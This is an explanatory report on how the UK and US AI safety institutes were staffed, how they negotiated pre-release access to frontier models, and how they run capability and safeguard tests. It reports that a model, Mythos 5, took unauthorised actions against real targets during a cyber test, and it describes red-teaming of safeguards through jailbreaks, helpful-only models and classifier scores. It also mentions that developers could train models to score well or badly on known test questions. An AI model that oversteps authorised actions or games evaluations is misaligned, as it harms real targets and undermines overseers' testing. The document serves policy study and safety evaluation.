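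By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partners, including Apollo Research, the security company Trail of Bits and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The Taskforce did not publish payments or contract terms in its progress reports, so outsiders could not tell how much any partner depended on its money. It had also hired researchers with experience at Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, but they were its own staff.

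There is no public evidence that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ever posted staff to the Taskforce or the institute, though it had asked the government for years to bring in technical experts and would have been an obvious source of secondees. The Centre's biography *Dr Jess Whittlestone* lists earlier posts at Cambridge and none in government, but a short biography could omit a brief or part-time posting. TIME reported that Whittlestone wanted to take extreme risks seriously without the conflicts of interest that come with working in industry. Leung had sat on the Centre's board, but the Taskforce recruited her from OpenAI.

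In Britain, Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. He had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, so the Taskforce was taking advice from someone connected to one of its partners. The board's seven founding members also included Matt Clifford, an investor and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the Bletchley summit.

### Assignments and fellowships in Washington

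Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, US federal agencies can borrow experts from universities and nonprofits on temporary assignments, and the two employers can share the cost. Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call the practice "governing by assignment" and present it as a response to a severe shortage of staff, especially in science and technology. The Institute for Law & AI considered it one of three promising ways to bring in AI specialists during a national security crisis, though each had significant limitations.

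Agencies with little money gain the most from nonprofit secondees, because a nonprofit can pay the whole salary. The public may then find it hard to tell whose interests a secondee serves. This was the main objection to the fellowships run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows, according to Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The foundation is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. When the article appeared, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Washington, including in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

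Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows in Congress should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select people for their belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular congressional offices. He added that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed "ideological diversity".

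The programme's connection to the US institute is indirect. The Commerce Department had not yet announced the institute when the article appeared, and none of the placements the article named was at NIST. Horizon placed fellows with Senator Todd Young, who later helped secure the institute's first $10 million, and on the House and Senate committees that later approved bills to establish it in law. But Young's office said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. These placements gave Horizon fellows access to people who shaped the institute, but there is no evidence that a fellow wrote its mandate.

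The US institute has recruited staff in several ways. Conrad Stosz came from the White House budget office in April 2024 on a temporary assignment, according to MeriTalk, and became the institute's permanent head of policy that August. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered AI experts federal jobs, guest researcher posts and arrangements through nonprofits. A 2026 advertisement for CAISI used "direct-hire authority", which lets an agency skip some of the usual hiring steps, because NIST had "a severe shortage of candidates" for such work.

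### The disputes over Christiano and RAND

Christiano went from advising the British to a full-time post in the American government. In March 2024, before the Commerce Department had announced the appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over it. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, who said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had chosen him herself. One of them said that the department had rushed him through hiring without telling staff.

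The employees objected to his links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider preventing an AI catastrophe one of the most important things anyone can do. The employees feared that this outlook would compromise NIST's reputation for objective measurement.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden's order had told NIST to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work. According to Christiano's official biography, he had also started the testing project that became METR. Kaushik nonetheless understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy about measuring hypothetical risks, and said it would be a shame for NIST to lose its best people over one appointment.

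Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Ars Technica found no public sign that anyone at NIST was thinking of leaving over the appointment. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so someone may have resigned quietly, but the anonymous accounts remained the only evidence of a revolt.

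The argument about RAND concerned money and influence on policy. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that NIST was planning to award research grants through the new institute without announcing a competition. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* named RAND as one of the intended recipients, citing two people familiar with the matter. The committee leaders also objected that some research in the field had not been through academic peer review, and cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example. Their complaint about competition holds regardless of RAND's views on AI, because an open competition would have let other laboratories apply.

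A later letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website alleged that Biden's executive order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. It also pointed out that Matheny was one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic.

VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarised an earlier Politico report that RAND researchers had been central to the order's requirements, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis, and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". The match between the testimony and the order is by itself weak evidence of RAND's influence, because other groups were making similar proposals. GovAI, for example, had also recommended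 that developers report large training runs. Drafts of the order showing which passages came from RAND would be much stronger evidence.

### Departures

Elizabeth Kelly, the first American director, left in February 2025 after a year in the post, the Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Most of her former staff were still on probation, according to Fortune, which made them easy to dismiss. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the new administration suggested on its first day that agencies consider firing probationary employees. In the American civil service, this status covers most new recruits and can also apply to experienced officials who have changed agencies or been promoted. The institute was barely a year old, and a young organisation that has just finished recruiting is especially exposed to such cuts.

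In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, and then removed him. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the department that it had ousted Burns after four days (Khanna (2026)). According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department said it had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post was right, Burns lost the job because of experience that qualified him for it. Excluding people who have worked at a leading company removes one kind of conflict of interest but shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

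His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that his departure left the centre without a permanent leader while Washington was rethinking its policy on frontier models. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started only weeks earlier, took over temporarily. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to name a new director within weeks.

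The British institute also changed leaders in 2026, with less disruption. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ in August. His successor was Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office said she would combine her new role at the institute with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The institute's recruitment page now lists Irving as its former chief scientist.

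#### Sunak and Clifford

The most criticised departures were those of people who had created or advised the British body and later joined Anthropic. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers on outside jobs, cleared Rishi Sunak to become a paid, part-time senior adviser there. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) concluded that the job could not reasonably be seen as a reward for his decisions as Prime Minister. Sunak had met Anthropic only as part of a group, in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. He promised his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

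The committee still saw a risk that Anthropic would gain unfair access to government. It barred Sunak from lobbying ministers for the company, contacting the government on its behalf or advising it on British government contracts. These limits lasted for two years from when he left office, so they expired in July 2026, less than a year after the committee set them. The ban on using privileged information had no end date, and a separate ban on paid lobbying still applied to him as a member of Parliament.

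Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 was harder to defend. He had been vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and later shaped much of Britain's AI policy. At Anthropic he became managing director of international affairs, handling its relations with governments outside North America. At first he planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called this a clear conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

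Matt Clifford's plan to chair ARIA while working at Anthropic lasted five days. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* contrasted a Guardian report that MPs had forced him out with Clifford's statement that the decision was his own. Tom Darling, a campaigner on AI policy, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. He called for a statutory cooling-off period before policymakers could join companies they had made policy for.

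An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid annoying it, even if nobody ever makes an offer. Taking a job there later does not prove that the official favoured the company while in office. A cooling-off period would reduce the incentive to do so, but it would also make government postings less attractive to researchers who plan to return to industry, and the institute depends on them.

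### The charge that one school of thought dominates

Politico claimed in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism and concerned with long-term risks largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* made a similar case against named individuals. It reported that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping the Taskforce plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he worked at the time.

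The critics feared this network would draw attention away from harms people were already suffering. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, listed bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and loss of privacy. She and others also suspected that talk of catastrophe suited the leading companies, since it could lead to licences that favoured them.

The financial links are more troubling than the shared philosophy. Open Philanthropy had funded at least two of the Taskforce's partners, RAND and the Center for AI Safety, and had given the latter $5.2 million. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. The funder was therefore connected to both organisations that helped with testing and companies whose models the Taskforce wanted to test. Clifford had a more direct tie to industry, since DeepMind's founders had invested in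 his company, Entrepreneur First.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that its grant to OpenAI had bought no shares, that its employee on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company, and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Moskovitz pledged to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. These answers deal with personal gain but do not remove the risk that people who share a funder also share assumptions and fail to question them.

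The British government relied on its ordinary rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving office. The department did not respond when Byline Times asked how those rules worked in practice, and outsiders could not check because there was no public record of who had stayed out of which decisions.

Hogarth's case is easier to verify. He told The New York Times that selling his stake in Anthropic had been an "expensive" choice. The newspaper reported that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, ignoring dilution from new shares, a holding worth $10,000 in early 2023 would be worth $2.25 million. By selling, Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave up a large possible gain and removed his financial reason to favour Anthropic.

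The hiring was also more varied than the critics suggested. The two secondees and Chowdhury worked on social effects, and Trail of Bits brought experience in conventional software security. Three of the seven founding advisers came from national security, as did Beaumont, and The New York Times lists the intelligence agencies among the institute's main sources of staff. Effective altruists were a prominent group in a small field, so any government looking in 2023 for people who had tested models for dangerous abilities would have hired some of them. The shortage of such people explains why they were there, but it does not make their judgement about which risks matter most any more reliable.

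### Evidence that staffing changed priorities

To show that these people changed what the institutes worked on, someone would need evidence, beyond a list of their backgrounds, that the priorities would have been different with other staff.

British ministers turned the Taskforce towards safety between May and September 2023. Most of the researchers joined too late to have caused that turn, though they may have influenced which dangers the team studied first. Rajkumar is an exception. He was the only one of them in the department when Hogarth arrived in June, and Hogarth credited him with materially influencing Britain's investment in frontier AI safety. In the United States, Biden's order directed NIST towards biological and cyber risks more than five months before Christiano was appointed, so Christiano's arrival cannot explain that choice, although RAND's earlier advice might.

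Yearly budgets and staff numbers for each area of risk would be more informative. If work on bias or fraud shrank soon after a group of new recruits arrived, and ministers had not asked for the change, staffing would be a likely cause. Records of rejected projects would help too, especially if they showed who opposed each one and why. National security officials have their own reasons to put weapons and cyberattacks first, so a focus on those dangers does not by itself show the influence of effective altruists.

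Showing favouritism towards a company would require different evidence. Independent testers could repeat the institute's work on models from several developers and check whether its results were consistently more lenient towards one of them. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This counts against a simple bias in Anthropic's favour, but the institute keeps much of its research private, and outsiders cannot compare how hard it pressed each company to fix the problems.

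The 2026 leadership changes at the British institute offer another test of whether the choice of staff affects its research. If de Zoete's team keeps the same research programme after the departures of Leung and Irving, the institute's mandate and security partners probably shaped the programme more than its first leaders did. If the work changes without new instructions from ministers, the critics will have better evidence that staffing matters.

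## Getting access to unreleased models

Neither institute had a legal right to see a model before its release, so both had to ask the companies for access. Britain asked first, in May 2023, when the Taskforce was a month old and had no chair yet.

### The promise at Downing Street

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the cabinet room. TIME, citing people with knowledge of the meeting, reported that the talk began politely with AI's benefits for the British economy before Sunak surprised the executives by raising its risks. He got each of them to agree to let British officials test their companies' latest models before release.

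In the joint statement that Downing Street issued that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the three executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, but the joint statement does not mention access to models. In TIME's account, Sunak asked why the three had signed the statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which was not published until six days later. Either he had seen it early or TIME's sources combined two conversations, so it is uncertain exactly what each man promised at the meeting.

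Sunak announced the deal on 12 June in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), saying the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had negotiated this wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

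The word "or" left room for two different promises. Early access means seeing a model before the public does. Priority access could mean no more than going to the front of the queue once the model is on sale. Several practical questions were open too:

- whether the testers would receive the weights, or only use the model through an API or a chat window
- whose computers the model would run on: government machines secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets, or the developer's own
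- who would see the tests, since a developer that hosts a model can read what people type into it
- how long before release the testing would start, and on which version of the model.

### The request for weights

In the weeks after the speech, the government asked for the models' weights. Having them would have let it run the models on its own machines and would have settled most of these questions in its favour.

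The companies would not consider giving the UK government their model weights. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from thieves and hostile states. A copy held by the government would have been one more to protect. The companies also feared that if one government got the weights, others would ask for them, including some that were not democracies.

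The government could have answered worries about security by offering to build a secure facility and let the developers inspect it. The worry about precedent is harder to answer, because the government could not have promised that no other country would make the same demand.

The government dropped the request once officials saw that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. According to TIME, officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. Jack Clark had estimated that July that API access would be enough for about 90% of the Taskforce's analysis. Talks about how far officials could examine the models continued as the government prepared for the November summit, according to a Financial Times report cited in Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*.

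Giving up access to the weights made little difference to the testers at first. In January 2025 the institute still lacked the equipment and specialists to look for dangers inside a frontier model, so it could not have made full use of the weights. But Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, told TIME that with the institute's level of access, some of the experiments needed to be more confident that a model lacked a dangerous ability could be done only inside the companies. He said that if the institute built a team for that work, "we will ask again, more intensely". Not having the weights therefore limits testing more as methods for inspecting models improve.

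### The compromise on logs and secrets

Without the weights, British testers had to send their questions to computers that the companies owned. Some researchers worried that employees could watch the tests and then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. The two sides settled on three terms:

- The companies would not keep logs of the institute's tests.
- Individual testers would not have to identify themselves.
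- The testers would not type classified information into the models.

A tester using an API cannot see what the developer's server records, so it has to trust the developer's promise about logs. The promise also makes faults harder for the developer to fix, because it cannot read the exact exchanges that exposed them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote about a year into its work, lists guarantees against logging among the things evaluators need. The institute also wanted to work out with companies how much to tell them, so that they could trust the results and fix the problems without learning the full method.

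To keep secrets out of the models, the testers used substitutes. Irving gave the example of asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He argued that a model that can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one.

Asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one works well for testing general laboratory skill, which carries over from one organism to another. It is less reliable when the danger depends on specific knowledge. If a developer had removed material about dangerous viruses from the training data, questions about harmless ones would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The model might also have learned a specific trick for making a weapon, which no question about a harmless virus would reveal. The institute acknowledged that it had to validate such stand-ins carefully with subject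 experts.

The companies also needed secrecy, because a leak from the testers could reveal an unreleased product to competitors. The institute gave code names to each main company and each pre-release exercise, and limited information about a test to a list of named people who needed it.

### Slow delivery

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Inflection and xAI joined the original three companies for the session on testing, along with ten countries and the European Union, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The UK government called the result a plan to test models before and after deployment, with a role for governments. But the leaders had only "recognised" the importance of working together, which is a weaker commitment than promising to deliver a named model by a certain date.

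The missing details soon caused friction. In early 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI pressed the institute to speed up its tests, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. They wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a flaw. These were reasonable questions for companies with launch dates and paying customers, and it is surprising that nobody had answered them before the companies agreed to take part.

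In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute the access it had requested before releasing their latest models. Google was probably the exception, since TIME later learned from three people that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before Google launched it that February. It is hard to say whether the other companies broke their word, because neither side had published an agreement that set out the companies' obligations.

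Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June, and OpenAI later did the same with its o1 model. By then the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. In November, British officials said the leading companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading" (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). They also said the legislation Labour had promised would make it easier to work with more companies, which suggests that the institute's reputation had not brought in every company they wanted.

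By this time the institute could describe good access much more exactly than Sunak's speech had. It wanted:

- the version that the public would use, and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests
- the ability to switch the other safeguards on and off
- a way to give the model extra training through an API, known as fine-tuning
- regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers, including their results
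- enough time to test, check the findings and report them before release.

Even the quickest automated tests took one to two weeks, including the time to check and write up the results, and the most thorough took several weeks. A developer could therefore hand over a model three days before launch and keep a promise of early access, but leave the testers too little time to find much. The institute was considering doing most of its testing on earlier, similar models, which developers could supply sooner. It would then have to show that the earlier model was similar enough to the released one.

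### The American agreements of 2024

The US institute put its arrangements in writing, with a separate memorandum of understanding for each company. NIST announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Zhu reported in *OpenAI collaborates with US AI Safety Institute for early safety testing* that Altman had already announced plans to give the institute early access to OpenAI's next major model. The table shows what NIST disclosed about the agreements and what its announcement left open.

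| Part of the agreement | What NIST disclosed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A memorandum of understanding with each company | The full text, and what happens if a company withholds a model |
| Access before release | The institute receives "major new models" | Which models count as major, and how many days the testers get |
| Access after release | The institute keeps access to those models | How long this lasts, and whether it covers later updates |
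| Joint research | Ways to evaluate abilities and risks, and to reduce the risks | Who chooses the projects and who may publish the results |
| Feedback | The institute suggests safety improvements, working closely with its British partner | Whether a company has to answer or act |

Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandums were not legally binding, and NIST did not announce any power to delay a release. A company could still launch a model if testers found something alarming the day before.

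NIST also did not specify the level of access. "Access to major new models" could mean use of a chat window or a copy of the weights. A company and the institute could also agree that a model was "major" but disagree about whether four days was enough time.

Access after release is useful even though any customer can then use the model, because developers keep changing their products after launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version and the public gets another with different safety features. A tester with access before and after launch can repeat the same tests and see whether the answers have changed. Connecting a model to new tools, such as web search, can also change what it can do.

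Including the British in the feedback let the two institutes combine their findings and avoid giving a company contradictory suggestions. It also made British access depend partly on American goodwill.

### Why the companies signed

Companies gave up some control over their launches by signing and received no disclosed payment, but they gained expertise that they could not easily hire. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that working with governments let the company draw on their knowledge of national security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is more specific, naming cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

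Reputation mattered too, particularly for OpenAI. In May 2024 it disbanded a team working on how to control more powerful future systems. In June a group of current and former staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter warning that AI companies had "only weak obligations" to share information with governments and probably would not share it voluntarily. According to SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024), the new agreements might placate the group. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, compared government testing to a stamp of approval that OpenAI would not want its rivals to get first. Both institutes' tests were too weak to justify such a stamp, but customers might not have known that.

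The timing drew attention to a third motive, a preference for national over state oversight. On 28 August, the day before NIST's announcement, the California State Assembly passed SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill that carried penalties. The state Senate approved it the next day. OpenAI, Google and Meta had written to California's lawmakers with concerns about the bill. Altman posted about OpenAI's agreement with NIST that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson read as a dig at SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

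A voluntary federal agreement let opponents of the bill argue that a competent national body was already doing the work. The bill better explains OpenAI's agreement than Anthropic's. Anthropic is not among the companies that Jackson lists as objecting to the bill, and it had asked for voluntary testing at NIST in April 2023, long before California's legislature took up the matter. OpenAI still favors a federal approach, arguing in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should fold the states' approaches into a single national regime.

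### How access deepened in 2025

On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of their work with the two institutes. These accounts are the most detailed public record of what "access" had come to mean, though each company had an interest in appearing open. The UK's AI Security Institute endorsed them the same day in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirming that both companies had given it the in-depth access it needed, including tools and details of safeguards that the public could not see.

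In May 2025, OpenAI began letting the UK institute attack its protections against biological misuse, before it released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It supplied helpful-only versions of its models, unfinished versions of its safeguards and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests, and it switched off selected safeguards so that they could examine the others separately. OpenAI would ordinarily have banned anyone who behaved as the testers did, so it also turned off its system for banning accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the testers' findings.

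Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous help. It supplied models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so that testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. Testers could also see the score the classifiers gave each message, so they could tell whether a small change in wording had brought an attack closer to success. This speeds up the search for weaknesses, because an attacker normally learns only whether a request succeeded.

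The US institute's access to OpenAI's products was less complete in at least one case. The institute, by then renamed CAISI, saw ChatGPT Agent early enough to learn how it worked, but tested its attacks on the version that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI fixed the reported weaknesses within one business day, which limited the harm that testing after release could have allowed.

Together, the two companies supplied most of what the UK institute had said it needed, though neither said it had handed over the weights or let the institute fine-tune its models. In 2023, anonymous testers had sent questions to a company that had promised not to look. The testers now worked closely with the engineers whose safeguards they were trying to break. This is probably better for testing safeguards, because the developer has to understand an attack to stop it. Secrecy still matters when measuring what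 a model can do, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them.

Google DeepMind was less forthcoming. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving the UK institute access, although a spokesperson said the company did share the model with the institute. In August a group of British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its commitments and asked it to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The definition matters because companies often release a "preview" or "experimental" version to the public first. If deployment begins only when the company removes that label, millions of people can use a model before its pre-deployment tests are due.

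### New American terms in 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force in their updated form. CAISI therefore had agreements with five developers. Meta and Amazon, which had taken part at Bletchley Park, were not among them.

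NIST revealed more about access than it had in 2024. Developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of government could join the evaluations and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convened. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the companies had still not released.

The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, where American testers may be able to ask about a dangerous virus directly rather than use a harmless substitute as British testers did. NIST did not disclose whether developers hand over the model weights for this testing or install a copy that they continue to control.

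NIST wrote that the agreements were flexible enough to allow quick responses as AI advanced. This flexibility makes sense for the people working under the agreements, since a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, but it makes the agreements harder for outsiders to assess. NIST announced no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release.

### Goodwill or compulsion

A body that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, and he thought that kind of relationship was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. A tester in this position might soften a report, leave a result unpublished or decline to press for more time. The institute often does not disclose its results or what the companies did about them. Its stated reasons, security and intellectual property, are plausible, but the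 lack of disclosure would also make it hard for outsiders to notice such leniency.

The British government also had reason to stay friendly with AI companies, since it wanted them to invest in the country. While the institute was still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the department signed a separate agreement with OpenAI on economic opportunities, the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. The two planned to look for ways to use advanced models across government and business.

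The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the UK institute and other regulators legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that appeared too unsafe. Companies would have to comply to operate in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the voluntary system to a drug trial in which the manufacturer sets the standards and the regulator cannot refuse approval. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that the industry might have to contribute through fees.

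Some also worried that voluntary testing might keep such laws from passing, since companies could cite their cooperation as proof that nobody needed to compel them. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the closer relations between developers and testers as part of a broader attempt to avoid strict rules in Britain and the United States.

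Defenders of the voluntary system reply that cooperation produces more than a law could. OpenAI argued that continuing work goes deeper than a single test before a launch, and Anthropic reported daily contact with the testers at critical times. A law can require a developer to hand over a model, but it would be harder to require engineers to explain which part of the safeguards worries them most, or to build a special version overnight to try a tester's idea.

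This is a good argument about how much the best relationships can achieve, but the evidence comes from two companies that chose to cooperate and to write about it. Britain's experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that the same system works less well when a developer is less willing. Governments also don't have to choose between voluntary cooperation and legal requirements. In medicine, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, companies help regulators design the measures used in clinical trials, but the regulator still decides whether a drug goes on sale. A law could guarantee institutes a few weeks with every new frontier model and leave companies free to offer more.

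A legal requirement to give access would also have limits in Britain. If it applied to products on the British market, it would not cover a model that an American company used only internally or offered only to American customers, so it might miss some of the most capable models.

One such model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company offered only to selected American organisations because of what it could do in cybersecurity and biology. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test it before release. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of the company's models. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

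The refusal came only weeks after the institute had reported that the previous version, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions against real targets during a cyber test. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, also reported that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off during the test, and that Anthropic had since paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its controls. Someone who distrusts voluntary access could see the refusal as punishment for bad news, but caution about a repeat would explain it equally well. The restriction to American organisations explains less, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

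The agreement was voluntary, so the institute could not require Anthropic to give a reason. The company's willingness to share models was not always enough either. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British before release, but it had dropped the request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

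## Running the tests and reporting the results

The UK institute (UK AISI) published its first test results in May 2024, all from models already available to the public. The testers found that even basic jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, defeated the models' safeguards. The institute said it had also tested one frontier model before release, but did not name it. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME identified eight months later. At the end of 2024, the UK and US institutes published fuller reports on their joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

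### Three kinds of test

Ilott and Leung explained in *Our First Year* that the institute combined several methods because no single test could show all of a model's risks. The cheapest method is a set of automated tasks. In the simplest version, software asks a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers, often with the help of a second model. In the more demanding version, the model works as an agent, using software tools to pursue a goal. The testers' program sends the model the task and a record of its steps so far, the model replies with a command, and the program runs the command and returns the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches the step limit. Many of the cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a string of characters in a practice system and check whether the model finds it.

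In the second method, an expert works with the model. In the joint test of Anthropic's model, when the model failed a cyber task on its own, British testers gave it hints or corrected it to see how much help it needed. This is closer to real misuse than an automated test, because an attacker would also step in when the model got stuck. But it is slow, and the result depends partly on the expert's skill.

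The third method, which the institutes call a human uplift study, tests whether a model helps novices. The testers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. In one such trial, described in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts had to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this figure compares odds rather than success rates, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 54% in the other group.

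Writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out, so the trial probably overstates how close those novices came to doing harm. The institute has also found that novices can complete hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is weaker evidence, because the keenest participants may have both used the model more and worked harder.

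### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024

Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested it for a limited period and gave the company their findings. Four weeks after the release, the institutes published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards.

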